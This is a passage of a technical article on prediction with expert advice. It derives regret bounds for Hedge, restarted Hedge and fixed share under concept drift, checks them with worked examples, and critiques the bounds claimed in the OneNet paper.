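# Restarted Hedge and fixed share: regret bounds for combining predictors when the environment changes

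## What does Hedge guarantee, and why is that not enough after a change?

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of machine learning that combines several forecasts of the same quantity when nobody knows beforehand which forecaster to trust. The forecasters are called experts, although an expert may be a person, a fixed rule or a trained model. In each round, every expert issues a forecast and a learner combines the forecasts using a set of weights. The true outcome then arrives, and each expert and the learner incur a loss that measures how wrong they were. The learner adjusts the weights before the next round. Météo-France, the French weather service, has for several years combined weather models in this way to predict air temperature. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) compares several weighting rules on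 that task, and *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) does the same for electricity demand in Slovakia and France.

Hedge, the standard weighting rule, multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that gets smaller as the expert's loss grows. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire named it in 1997, building on earlier exponential-weighting methods by Volodymyr Vovk and by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. The classical guarantee compares the learner with the single best expert over the whole sequence. If the best expert changes partway through, the learner can do badly even though the guarantee still holds. The two main repairs keep Hedge's update and most of its proof. Restarts periodically reset the weights to equal values, and fixed share gives a little weight back to every expert after each round.

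### The update and its bound

Number the experts 1 to N and the rounds 1 to T. Before round t the learner holds a weight wᵢ(t) for each expert i; the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Expert i then incurs a loss ℓᵢ(t) between 0 and 1, and the learner incurs the weighted average

h(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) ℓᵢ(t).

A learner who must follow one expert can pick expert i with probability wᵢ(t), which makes h(t) the expected loss. A learner who can average the forecasts with the same weights has a loss of at most h(t) whenever the loss is a convex function of the forecast, as squared error is.

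Hedge starts from equal weights, 1/N each, and after every round sets

wᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)) / Σⱼ wⱼ(t) exp(−η ℓⱼ(t)).

The denominator only makes the new weights sum to 1. The learning rate η controls how strongly one round's loss changes the weights. Since the factors multiply over time, wᵢ(t+1) is proportional to exp(−η Lᵢ(t)), where Lᵢ(t) is expert i's total loss over rounds 1 to t. Hedge therefore only has to store one number per expert, its total loss. Because only the total matters, a loss from 900 rounds ago affects the weights as much as a loss from the last round.

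Static regret is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single expert, minᵢ Lᵢ(T). With η = √(8 ln N / T), Hedge's static regret is at most √(T ln N / 2) on every sequence of losses in [0,1].

The proof is short. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, arrange it around an auxiliary quantity, the mix loss:

m(t) = −(1/η) ln Σᵢ wᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)).

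This approaches the weighted average h(t) as η shrinks towards 0, and moves towards the smallest of the experts' losses as η grows.

Start with the total mix loss. Let W(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−η Lᵢ(t)), so that W(0) = 1. Hedge's weight on expert i in round t is exp(−η Lᵢ(t−1)) divided by N·W(t−1), and putting this into the definition of the mix loss turns the sum inside the logarithm into W(t)/W(t−1). The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so when the mix losses of rounds 1 to T add up, every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains of this telescoping sum is

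Σₜ m(t) = −(1/η) ln W(T).

W(T) is an average of N positive terms, so it is at least as large as the best expert's term alone, (1/N) exp(−η minᵢ Lᵢ(T)). Taking logarithms gives

Σₜ m(t) ≤ minᵢ Lᵢ(T) + (ln N)/η.

The remaining step bounds the distance between the mix loss and the loss that the learner really incurs. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form needed here, concerns any random variable X that takes values in [0,1]: ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8. (The 1/8 is half of 1/4, the largest variance that such a variable can have.) Let X be the loss of an expert drawn at random with the learner's weights. Then E[X] = h(t), the left-hand side is −η m(t), and rearranging gives h(t) ≤ m(t) + η/8. Summing over T rounds and combining this with the bound on the total mix loss yields

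static regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term grows as η shrinks, because the learner is slower to find the best expert, and the second grows with η, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes both terms equal to √(T ln N / 8), so their sum is √(T ln N / 2).

For N = 2 and T = 1,000, this gives η ≈ 0.074 and a static regret of at most 18.6, or less than 0.02 per round. With 100 experts, the bound rises only to 48. In general, no learner can guarantee much better. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two experts has loss 1 while the other has loss 0. Whatever its weights, every learner then has an expected loss of 500 over 1,000 rounds, while the better of the two experts loses about 12.6 less on average, so the learner's expected regret is about 12.6. De Rooij and colleagues point out that √(T ln N / 2) matches the lower bound in the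 field's standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi.

Tuning η requires knowing T in advance. When T is unknown, a learning rate that falls over time does nearly as well. Chernov (2010) proves in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* that setting η = √(4 ln N / t) in round t keeps the static regret below √(T ln N), which is √2 times the tuned bound.

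### When the learner's loss is the mix loss

In the proof, the √T comes entirely from using Hoeffding's lemma to convert mix loss to weighted-average loss. A learner whose own loss is the mix loss doesn't need that step. With η = 1, the mix loss in round t is −ln Σᵢ wᵢ(t) exp(−ℓᵢ(t)), and by the telescoping argument alone, the learner's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln N. This bound is 0.69 for two experts and 4.6 for a hundred. It does not depend on T or require the losses to lie in [0,1].

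The mix loss has a natural interpretation when experts predict probabilities. Suppose expert i assigns probability pᵢ to the event that then happens, and its loss is the usual logarithmic score, −ln pᵢ. The mix loss is then −ln Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ, the logarithmic score of the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. De Rooij and colleagues note that Hedge's weights in this case are the Bayesian posterior probabilities of the experts.

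Some other losses also avoid the √T term in the regret bound. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives the general condition, called mixability. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any weights, some single forecast loses no more than the mix loss. Squared error is mixable when forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. In that case exp(−(x − y)²/2) is a concave function of the forecast x, so the weighted average of the forecasts loses at most the mix loss at η = 1/2, and the static regret is at most 2 ln N. For general losses, known only to lie in [0,1], the √T term remains.

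### Hedge is not exponentiated gradient

Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth introduced exponentiated gradient (EG) in 1997. It uses the same multiplicative update as Hedge, but replaces expert i's own loss in the exponent with the i-th component of the gradient of the combined forecast's loss. For squared error, that component is 2(ŷ − y)xᵢ, where ŷ is the combined forecast, y is the outcome and xᵢ is expert i's forecast. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) derives EG as exponential weighting on linearised losses, meaning losses replaced by their tangent at the current weights.

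For example, consider a case where the truth is always 0, expert 1 always predicts 1, and expert 2 always predicts −2. Their squared errors are 1 and 4 in every round, so under Hedge the ratio of the first weight to the second grows by a factor of exp(3η) per round. The combined forecast starts at −0.5, passes through 0 when expert 1 holds two thirds of the weight, and then approaches 1. Its squared error therefore approaches 1 per round, which is the error of the best single expert.

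EG finds the mixture with weights (2/3, 1/3), which is never wrong because 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0. At equal weights, the combined forecast is −0.5 and the two gradient components are −1 and 2, so expert 1 gains weight and expert 2 loses it. As the combined forecast approaches 0, both components shrink to 0 and the weights stop moving. If the weight on expert 1 overshoots 2/3, the signs reverse and EG moves it back, provided η is small enough. Under EG, a badly wrong expert can gain weight if its error has the opposite sign to the current combination's error. This can't happen under Hedge, whose update uses only each expert's own error.

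The guarantees differ accordingly. For a convex loss f, the tangent at the current weights w lies below the function, so for every mixture q

f(w) − f(q) ≤ ∇f(w) · (w − q).

The right-hand side is linear in q. A linear function over all mixtures reaches its minimum at a single expert, so a regret bound against the best single expert for the linearised losses is also a regret bound against the best mixture for the original losses. Devaine et al. and Pfitzner et al. both call this the gradient trick. If every linearised loss lies between −M and M, the regret against the best mixture is at most M√(2T ln N). In the example M = 8, so EG's total squared error over 1,000 rounds is at most 298, whereas Hedge's approaches 1,000.

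*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) mixes up the two benchmarks. Its forecasting system combines two neural networks, one that models each variable's history separately and one that models the links between variables. The paper calls its weighting rule exponentiated gradient descent, but the formula has each expert's own squared error in the exponent, so it is Hedge. The paper then states a regret bound of √(2T ln N) against the best mixture. The example above, with all its numbers halved, contradicts this bound. The experts then predict 1/2 and −1, with squared errors of 1/4 and 1. With the learning rate that *OneNet* prescribes, Hedge's combined forecast accumulates a squared error of about 228 over 1,000 rounds, while the mixture (2/3, 1/3) accumulates none and the stated bound is 37. The proof correctly establishes the bound against a single expert, but its last line replaces that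 expert's total loss with the smaller total loss of the best mixture, which makes the inequality invalid. The result is correct as a bound against the best single expert, though it is twice as large as the one proved above.

### Drift, and four ways to measure regret

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data, and it often changes which predictor is best. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the usual formal definition, a difference in the joint probability distribution of inputs X and outcomes y between two points in time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds a start and an end to each drift, and separates abrupt drifts, where the distribution jumps, from incremental ones, where it changes continuously. In a virtual drift, only the distribution of the inputs changes, and the relationship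 between input and outcome can stay the same. Drift matters to a learner who combines experts only to the extent that it changes the experts' losses relative to one another. If every expert's loss rises by the same amount, the increase correctly has no effect on Hedge's weights.

The proof of Hedge's bound uses only the range of the losses. It doesn't assume a probability distribution, independence between rounds or stationarity. Devaine and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold for all sequences, without a stochastic model. Pfitzner and colleagues treat the experts as black boxes, but remark that a framework in which an adversary picks the worst outcome is too pessimistic for temperatures, since forecasts don't affect the weather. Drift therefore can't invalidate the bound. With two experts and 1,000 rounds, static regret is at most 18.6 whether or not the environment changes. But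 static regret compares the learner with the best single expert, and drift can leave no single expert that was good throughout. The learner can then have low regret and still predict poorly.

Researchers therefore vary the comparator. Four versions matter here, and each subtracts a different quantity from the learner's loss.

| Measure | Comparator | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Static regret | the best single expert over all T rounds | Σₜ h(t) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢ(t) |
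| Interval regret | the best single expert on a stretch of consecutive rounds | the same difference, with both sums over that stretch only |
| Shifting regret | the best sequence of experts with S segments, hence S − 1 switches | Σₜ h(t) − the total loss of that sequence |
| Dynamic regret | the best expert in every single round | Σₜ h(t) − Σₜ minᵢ ℓᵢ(t) |

Shifting regret with S = 1 is static regret, and with S = T it is dynamic regret. Shifting regret is the sum of the interval regrets on the pieces between comparator switches, and *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. An algorithm with a good bound on every interval therefore has a shifting bound too. But a learner with low total regret over the whole sequence may still have done very badly on a short stretch.

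Interval regret is also called adaptive regret, and shifting regret is also called tracking or switching regret. Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, uses "dynamic regret" for regret against a comparator with a limited number of switches, which is shifting regret in the table. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, use "dynamic regret" for regret against any changing sequence of comparators, and reserve "worst-case dynamic regret" for regret against the best choice in each round.

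They also warn that this worst-case version can reward overfitting to individual losses. For example, suppose two experts each have loss 0 or 1 in every round, decided by independent fair coin flips. The environment never changes and there is nothing to learn, so any learner expects to lose 500 over 1,000 rounds. The best expert in each round loses only when both coins come up 1, about 250 times in all. Every learner therefore has dynamic regret of about 250, all of it due to noise. Shifting regret with a small S largely avoids this, because its comparator can switch only a few times and so cannot follow individual flips.

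In 2015, Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire showed that, for experts under weighted-average loss, an algorithm with the best possible regret on every interval (the local measure) also has the best possible regret against a changing comparator (the global measure). Wang and colleagues show that this does not hold in general, for instance when the learner chooses a point from a Euclidean ball instead of a set of weights.

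### The swap

Suppose there are N = 2 experts and T = 1,000 rounds. Expert A has loss 0 in each of the first 500 rounds and loss 1 in each round after that. Expert B has the reverse. Hedge runs with the tuned learning rate, η ≈ 0.074.

Over the first 500 rounds, expert B's total loss grows by 1 per round, A's weight climbs towards 1, and the learner loses about 9.6, nearly all of it in the first 50 rounds. At the change, B's weight is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. From round 501 on, expert A is always wrong, so its total loss grows by 1 per round while B's stays constant, and A's lead shrinks from 500 by 1 per round. After 250 of these rounds, B's weight is still below 10⁻⁸. It stays under 1% for about 440 rounds after the change and reaches one half only after round 1,000, when the lead is gone and the sequence is over. The learner loses about 490.9 in the second half and about 500.5 in total.

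Each expert loses exactly 500, so Hedge's static regret is 0.5, against an upper bound of 18.6. This is an excellent result by the measure for which Hedge is optimal. But against a comparator that follows A and then B and loses nothing, Hedge's shifting regret is 500.5. Its dynamic regret is the same, and its interval regret on rounds 501 to 1,000 is 490.9. A learner that ignored the data and kept equal weights would have lost 500, slightly less than Hedge.

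The learner's total loss hardly depends on the learning rate η. When A leads by k, B's weight is 1/(1 + exp(ηk)). The learner's loss is B's weight in the first half and A's weight in the second. The two weights sum to 1, so two rounds with the same lead, one from each half, have a combined loss of exactly 1. The leads 1 to 499 occur once in each half and contribute 499. Round 1, with lead 0, adds 1/2, and round 501, with lead 500, adds almost 1 unless η is very small. In general the total is T/2 + 1/2 − 1/(1 + exp(ηT/2)), which lies between T/2 and T/2 + 1/2 for every η.

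This proves that Hedge's shifting regret can grow in proportion to T with a single switch, for any η. *Learning Piecewise Lipschitz Functions in Changing Environments* (Balcan, Dick and Sharma, 2020) proves the same for exponential weighting over a continuous range of options. In its example, rewards favour the left half of an interval for the first T/2 rounds and the right half for the rest. During the second phase, the left half's total reward is still at least as high, so it keeps at least half the probability and the expected regret is at least T/4. The constant is cruder than in the pairing argument, but the proof needs only that a better total gives a larger weight. It therefore also covers learning rates that vary over time, like Chernov's, as long as the weights depend on the experts' total losses. The problem also occurs with squared error, despite its good static bound. If A forecasts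 0, B forecasts 1 and the outcome changes from 0 to 1 halfway through, the learner's forecast stays near 0 until A's lead has gone.

Hu gives the same explanation for Hedge in general, that an expert whose weight has become very small recovers only gradually, even once it is the best. In the swap, a learner who followed the change perfectly would lose nothing and have a static regret of −500, so Hu has the sign wrong in writing that a learner who follows the changes well may still have a large static regret. Static regret is a weak target because an average loss of 0.5 per round already looks like success.

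### Why the old lead sets the pace

The size of the delay follows from a one-round version of Hedge's bound, which Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, use as the starting point for all their results. The update formula makes the mix loss exactly equal to ℓᵢ(t) + (1/η) ln(wᵢ(t+1)/wᵢ(t)), for every expert i. Hoeffding's step adds η/8, so

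h(t) − ℓᵢ(t) ≤ (1/η) ln(wᵢ(t+1)/wᵢ(t)) + η/8.

Whenever the learner does worse than expert i by more than η/8, expert i's weight must grow. Now add up these inequalities over an interval that starts at round r and has length L. The logarithms telescope, the final weight is at most 1, and

interval regret ≤ (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ(r)) + ηL/8,

where i is the best expert on the interval. If the interval starts at round 1, the weight is 1/N and the static bound comes back. If it starts later, everything hangs on the weight that expert i has left at that moment. In the swap, B's weight at the change is about exp(−500η), and the first term is (1/η) × 500η = 500. The learning rate cancels. Hedge has, in effect, to pay back the old lead in full, one unit of loss at a time, before the new best expert outweighs the old one.

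After a change, how long Hedge takes to favor the new best expert depends on how fast that expert closes the gap. If expert A is better than expert B by 0.1 per round for 1,000 rounds, its lead is 100. If B is then better by 0.05 per round, it needs 2,000 rounds to catch up, twice as long as A was the better expert. The delay is the same even if B is clearly better over the last 200 rounds, because Hedge uses a running total in which recent rounds count no more than earlier ones.

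### What a larger learning rate buys and costs

Raising η does not help in an example from Zhang and colleagues, where predictor A is better for 50 rounds and the other predictor is better for the next 50. At η = 0.01, A's weight climbs to only 0.62 by round 50 and drifts back to one half by round 100, so the learner never strongly favors either predictor. At η = 1, A's weight is close to 1 after a few rounds and stays there through most of the second half before falling steeply at the end. The total losses, from the formula above, are 50.1 at η = 0.01 and 50.5 at η = 1. OneNet calls this slow response to the change the slow switch phenomenon.

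A larger η makes the crossover sharper but not earlier, since two experts have equal weights exactly when their total losses are equal, at any learning rate. The benefit therefore appears only once the old lead has run out. Suppose the change comes after 100 of the 1,000 rounds, so that A leads by 100 and B is the better expert for the remaining 900. Hedge loses about 110 at η ≈ 0.074 and about 101.5 at η = 1. The larger rate reduces the loss by roughly 9, at the start and around the crossover, but cannot reduce the other 100. The two-segment comparator again loses nothing.

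A large η does badly on data where the lead keeps changing hands. De Rooij and colleagues give an example in which one expert has losses 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with both continuing to alternate. The two do about equally well over time, but whichever has the smaller total loses the next round. As η grows without limit, Hedge turns into Follow-the-Leader, which puts all its weight on the expert with the smallest total so far. Follow-the-Leader is wrong in every round after the first, and its regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500. At η = 1, Hedge puts 62% of its weight on the current leader, and its static regret is about 123. At the tuned rate of 0.074, the regret is about 9.6. These last two figures are close to the term ηT/8, which is 125 at η = 1 and 9.3 at the tuned rate, so Hoeffding's step is nearly tight on this sequence.

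Real data are rarely as adversarial as the worst case, and Pfitzner and colleagues observe that the theoretically optimal η can be too cautious in practice. Follow-the-Leader does very well when losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, because the leader then changes only a finite number of times. A forecaster with stable data may well gain from a higher η. After a change, however, a higher η doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the cumulative losses without changing their order. Zhang and colleagues instead discard these totals and reset the weights to 1/N every K rounds.

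## What does restarting Hedge every K rounds guarantee?

Resetting the weights to 1/N every K rounds ensures that the new best expert never has to make up a deficit of more than K against the old one, and the next reset removes whatever remains. But resetting also discards useful information when nothing has changed, so the learner has to find the good expert again in every block.

The algorithm divides the T rounds into blocks of K rounds. At the start of each block it resets every expert's weight to 1/N, discarding all information from earlier blocks, and then runs Hedge as before. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) describes a general restarting procedure that works with any algorithm that has a static guarantee, and applies it to losses that drift gradually.

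The learning rate has to fit the block, so η = √(8 ln N / K). With N = 10 experts and blocks of K = 252 rounds, this gives η = 0.27. Tuning the rate for a whole sequence of T = 1,000,000 rounds would instead give 0.0043. At that rate, the ratio between two weights can change by a factor of at most 3 within a block, so the learner would barely move away from equal weights before the next reset.

### The bound against S segments

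The comparator is now a sequence of experts with S segments, and so S − 1 switches. In a block without a switch, the comparator follows one expert, so the static bound applies with K in place of T, and the learner loses at most √(K ln N / 2) more than the comparator.

Suppose instead that the comparator follows expert A for the first a rounds of a block and expert B for the other K − a. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, A's total loss over the block exceeds the comparator's by at most K − a, and B's exceeds it by at most a. The smaller of these bounds is at most K/2, so the best single expert in the block is at most K/2 worse than the comparator. Hedge is at most √(K ln N / 2) worse than that expert.

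If a block contains s switches, the comparator's longest piece covers at least K/(s+1) rounds. Staying with the expert of that piece costs at most K·s/(s+1) extra, which never exceeds s·K/2. Each switch thus adds at most K/2, and a switch that coincides with a reset adds nothing. Summing over T/K blocks gives

shifting regret ≤ T √(ln N / (2K)) + (S − 1) K/2.

(If K does not divide T, the number of blocks rounds up.) Call the two parts the restart cost and the switch cost. The restart cost falls as K grows and the switch cost rises. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the sum is smallest when the restart cost is exactly twice the switch cost, which happens at

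K = (T² ln N / (2 (S − 1)²))^(1/3),

and the bound becomes

shifting regret ≤ 1.5 (T² (S − 1) ln N / 2)^(1/3).

In the swap example, where two experts exchange roles after 500 of 1,000 rounds, this gives K ≈ 70 and a bound of about 105. The comparator has zero loss here, so the learner's shifting regret equals its total loss.

| Restart period K | Bound on shifting regret | Actual loss on the swap |
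|---|---|---|
| 20 | 142 | 79 |
| 70 | 105 | 51 |
| 100 | 109 | 32 |
| 300 | 184 | 121 |
| 1,000 (plain Hedge) | 519 | 500.5 |

K = 100 does best here only because a reset falls exactly on the change. With K = 300, the change comes 200 rounds into the second block, and the learner loses nearly all of the 100 rounds that remain until the next reset. With K = 70, the change comes 10 rounds into a block and adds little loss. Most of the loss of 51 comes from the other 14 blocks, which each add about 2.7 because the learner has to find the better expert again.

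Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Corralling a Larger Band of Bandits*, reach the same rate for a harder problem, in which the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. They bound the regret in each block that contains a switch by the block's full length instead of half, which gives total regret of order S^(1/3) T^(2/3), a result they call suboptimal. Their printed restart period, (T/S)^(1/3), looks like a mistake. Balancing the two terms in their bound gives (T/S)^(2/3), whereas the printed period would give regret of order T^(5/6) S^(1/6).

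Choosing K requires an estimate of S, but the estimate can be rough. Doubling the best period raises the bound by 14%, and halving it raises the bound by 11%. The best K is proportional to (S − 1)^(−2/3), so a learner who expects one-eighth of the actual number of switches chooses a period four times too long, which raises the bound by 67%.

### Why the exponent is 2/3 and not 1/2

If the learner knew when the comparator switches and reset its weights at exactly those rounds, no block would contain a switch. The regret bound for a segment of length D would be √(D ln N / 2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these bounds add up to at most √(S T ln N / 2), with equality when all segments have the same length. For fixed S, this total grows like T^(1/2).

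Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2018), in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse*, prove a bound of this kind for Condor, a method that resets its weights when a drift detector fires or after a maximum number of rounds. Condor's pool of experts grows as it trains new models, so a sum of logarithms replaces S ln N. The comparator in their theorem may change only at Condor's resets. The bound therefore has no term for changes that the detector misses or flags late, whereas with periodic restarts, a change between restarts can increase regret by as much as K/2.

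A learner that restarts at fixed intervals can't place its restarts so well. If its blocks were as long as the average segment, restarting would add regret of order √(ST), but a switch could fall in the middle of almost every block, and the switches would add about T/2. The blocks therefore have to be much shorter than the segments. If changes come D rounds apart on average, the best K grows only like D^(2/3), and the regret per round shrinks like D^(−1/3) instead of D^(−1/2). With ten experts and a change every 4,000 rounds, the best K is about 265, so the learner restarts about 15 times per segment when once would be enough.

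Over a million rounds, made up of 250 segments of 4,000 rounds each, restarting Hedge at the start of every segment would guarantee a shifting regret of at most 17,000, while periodic restarts guarantee at most 98,900.

A learner can achieve an exponent of 1/2 instead of 2/3 without knowing when the changes happen. Gopalan and Seethamraju (2015), in *Lecture 8*, describe a learner that treats every sequence of experts with at most S − 1 switches as an expert and runs Hedge over all of them. The static bound then holds with ln N replaced by the logarithm of the number of sequences. For the swap, there are 2,000 such sequences, and the bound is 62 instead of 105. In the example with 250 segments, the bound is about 37,800, which is more than twice the 17,000 for known change times but well under half of what periodic restarts guarantee. The learner in that example would need about e^2,860 weights,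 which is too many to store.

A tighter proof could not improve the exponent 2/3 either, because for every K there is a sequence on which the learner's regret has the same order as the bound. Suppose there are two experts, one with loss 0 and the other with loss 1 in every round, and they exchange roles S − 1 times, each time in the middle of a block. The comparator again has zero loss, so the learner's regret equals its loss. In a block without an exchange, this is about (ln 2)/η, or 0.29√K, which is half of the block's bound. In a block with an exchange, it is at least K/2, by the same pairing of rounds that explained the swap.

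*Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (Mhaisen and Iosifidis, 2026) proves a similar lower bound for a related learner, which draws its decisions at random and incurs a fixed penalty whenever its decision changes. Against a comparator with τ switches, no fixed restart period brings that learner's regret below the order of T^(2/3) τ^(1/3) / log T. The proof uses a single random source of losses that causes high regret for every period from 4 to T/τ, so tuning the period to the source doesn't help. A separate construction repeats a hard sequence in every block, which gives the learner regret of order T/√K even against a comparator that never switches.

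Both arguments rely on the learner using a single restart period. Mhaisen and Iosifidis recover the square-root rate, up to logarithmic factors, by combining copies of their learner that restart every 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. *Online Convex Optimisation* (2024) also uses copies of Hedge whose restart periods are powers of two.

### The bound on an interval

In their work on OneNet, Zhang and colleagues analyse the same algorithm's regret against the best expert on one stretch of L consecutive rounds, rather than against a comparator that switches over the whole sequence. They choose K = L^(2/3) and conclude that this interval regret is of order L^(2/3), which they write as T^(2n/3) by setting L = T^n with n between 0 and 1.

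To check this, cut the interval at the resets. This gives at most L/K whole blocks, and usually a partial block at each end.

Each whole block costs at most √(K ln N / 2), as before.

The partial block at the right end begins with a reset, so the learner starts it with equal weights and the untuned form of Hedge's bound applies. If c of the block's rounds lie inside the interval, the regret over those rounds is at most (ln N)/η + ηc/8. Since c is less than K, this is below √(K ln N / 2), the bound for a whole block.

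At the left end, the interval begins in a block that is already running. The learner arrives with weights that earlier rounds have shaped, possibly with nearly all of its weight on an expert that has just become bad. No argument about equal weights applies. In general the only safe statement is that b remaining rounds can't cost more than b, which is less than K. Together,

interval regret ≤ (L/K + 1) √(K ln N / 2) + K.

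With K = L^(2/3), both L/√K and K equal L^(2/3), so the claimed order is correct.

Regret at the left end of the interval can be of order K. If expert A is right for the first half of a block, and the interval begins just as B becomes right instead, the learner loses most of the next K/2 rounds. The regret can't be much larger than that. If the interval begins a rounds into the block, A's lead is at most a, and the one-round version of Hedge's bound limits the regret on the remaining b = K − a rounds to a + (ln N)/η + ηb/8. The regret is also at most b, so it is at most the average of the two limits, which is at most K/2 plus half of √(K ln N / 2).

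The start of an interval therefore adds about as much to the regret bound as a switch does. Apart from rounding, the interval bound is the S-segment bound for L rounds with one switch, which is about 1.5 (L² ln N / 2)^(1/3).

Zhang and colleagues allow regret of order K at both ends, which is more than the right end needs but doesn't change the rate. They also bound the regret over a whole block by 2√(K ln(N(N − 1))), citing their Proposition 1. That expression instead bounds internal regret, which measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one expert with another. For ten experts and K = 252, it gives 67 where Hedge's own bound gives 17, but the rate is again unchanged.

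### The comparator in Proposition 1

The earlier two-expert example is a counterexample to Proposition 1, the regret bound against the best mixture. The proposition's printed statement also includes an intermediate quantity that is even harder to bound. This quantity is a form of dynamic regret, because it subtracts the loss of the best mixture chosen separately for each round.

Suppose one expert always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the outcomes follow a fair coin. The weighted average of the experts' squared errors is 1/2 per round in expectation, while the best mixture in each round has zero error. Over 1,000 rounds the intermediate quantity is about 500, but the proposition implies that it is below 37.

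The proof in appendix B.1 tracks the logarithm of the sum of the unnormalised weights, as is usual, instead of using that quantity. It bounds each round with exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which is simpler than Hoeffding's inequality but gives a term of ηT/2 instead of ηT/8, doubling the final bound. This step is valid once the losses have been scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The proof goes wrong only in its last line, so it still establishes a bound against the best single expert. The interval result uses the per-block regret bound from Proposition 1, so it holds against the best single expert on the interval, not the best mixture. To compete with the best mixture, a learner can run exponentiated gradient inside each block and restart it in the same way. If the linearised losses lie between −M and M, the regret on each block is then at most M√(2K ln N), and the rest of the argument carries over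 with different constants.

### Is it better than √T?

Zhang and colleagues point out that T^(2n/3) is smaller than √T whenever n is below 3/4, and they describe the bound for intervals of T^n rounds as tighter than Hedge's bound over the whole sequence. For n up to 1/2, this comparison is uninformative, because the interval has at most √T rounds and no learner can lose more than 1 per round. Even a learner who always follows the worst expert therefore has an interval regret of at most √T. One of the two examples in the appendix falls in this range, with L = T^(1/4) and K = T^(1/6). For a million rounds, that is an interval of 32 rounds with a reset every 10.

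The comparison is informative only for intervals with n between 1/2 and 3/4. For example, if T = 1,000,000, N = 10 and L = 4,000, then n = 0.6 and K = L^(2/3) ≈ 252. Hedge without restarts has a static regret of at most 1,073 over the million rounds. Restarted Hedge has a regret of at most about 540 on the interval, with at most 15.9 × 17 ≈ 270 from the whole blocks, 252 from the left end and 17 from the right end. The sharper limit on the left end reduces the total to about 400.

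However, the 1,073 is a static bound, so it doesn't limit Hedge's regret on a particular stretch of 4,000 rounds and isn't directly comparable with the 540. Suppose another expert leads by 10,000 when the stretch begins, and the new best expert gains 1 on it per round. At the tuned rate of 0.0043, the new expert's weight is still below 10⁻¹¹ when the stretch ends, so Hedge's regret against that expert is nearly 4,000. The fair comparison is between 540 and 4,000, which favours restarts far more than the published comparison does.

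The advantage of restarting depends on the lead that experts carry over from earlier rounds. If all ten experts have equal weights when the interval begins, the one-round bound limits plain Hedge's regret there to (ln N)/η + ηL/8 ≈ 539, almost the same as for restarted Hedge. Restarts protect the learner against bad starting weights, but they don't make it learn faster from good ones.

The constants also lower the crossover length. Without them, the interval bound stays below √T up to L = T^(3/4), or about 31,600 rounds for T = 10^6. With ten experts and the sharper form of the bound, 1.5 (L² ln N / 2)^(1/3) reaches √(T ln N / 2) ≈ 1,073 at roughly 17,800 rounds.

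If a single expert is best throughout, restarting gives a worse guarantee over the whole sequence than plain Hedge. With K = 252, the regret bound is about 67,600, which is √(T/K), or 63, times plain Hedge's 1,073. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this loss in order terms, since their bound at n = 1 is T^(2/3). In that case a longer period can be used, but with K = 10,000 the bound is still 10,730, ten times that of plain Hedge.

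Their proposition refers to "any period of time", but K depends on the length of that period, and a learner has to fix K before it knows which interval will matter. If it chooses K = 252 and the interval has 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 6,900, compared with 3,400 for K of about 2,260. If the interval has only 100 rounds, it may lie entirely inside one block and start with the wrong expert far ahead, and the learner can lose nearly all 100. K = 23 would have limited the loss to about 34.

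Zhang and colleagues concede that K is hard to choose. OneNet's final design adds a learned correction to Hedge's weights.

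## How does fixed share follow changes without a reset?

Fixed share gives every expert a little weight after each round, so an expert that has done badly for a long time can still regain weight quickly once it becomes the best. The learner never discards its weights and needs no restart period. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced the method for data that fall into segments, each with a different best expert. Like Hedge, fixed share stores one weight per expert and does a constant amount of work per weight in each round.

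### The update

A round has a loss step and a share step. The loss step applies Hedge's update to wᵢ(t) and stores the result as an intermediate weight vᵢ(t). The share step takes the fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the N experts:

wᵢ(t+1) = α/N + (1 − α) vᵢ(t).

With ten experts and a sharing rate of α = 0.01, the share step lowers an expert's weight of 0.9 only to 0.892, but raises a weight of 10⁻¹² to about 0.001, a billionfold increase. At α = 0 the learner is plain Hedge, and at α = 1 its weights stay equal. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, describe the share step as mixing the current weights with the learner's initial weights.

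The proof below needs only two properties of the share step. Every expert starts every round with a weight of at least α/N, and sharing reduces an expert's weight by at most a fraction α.

### The proof

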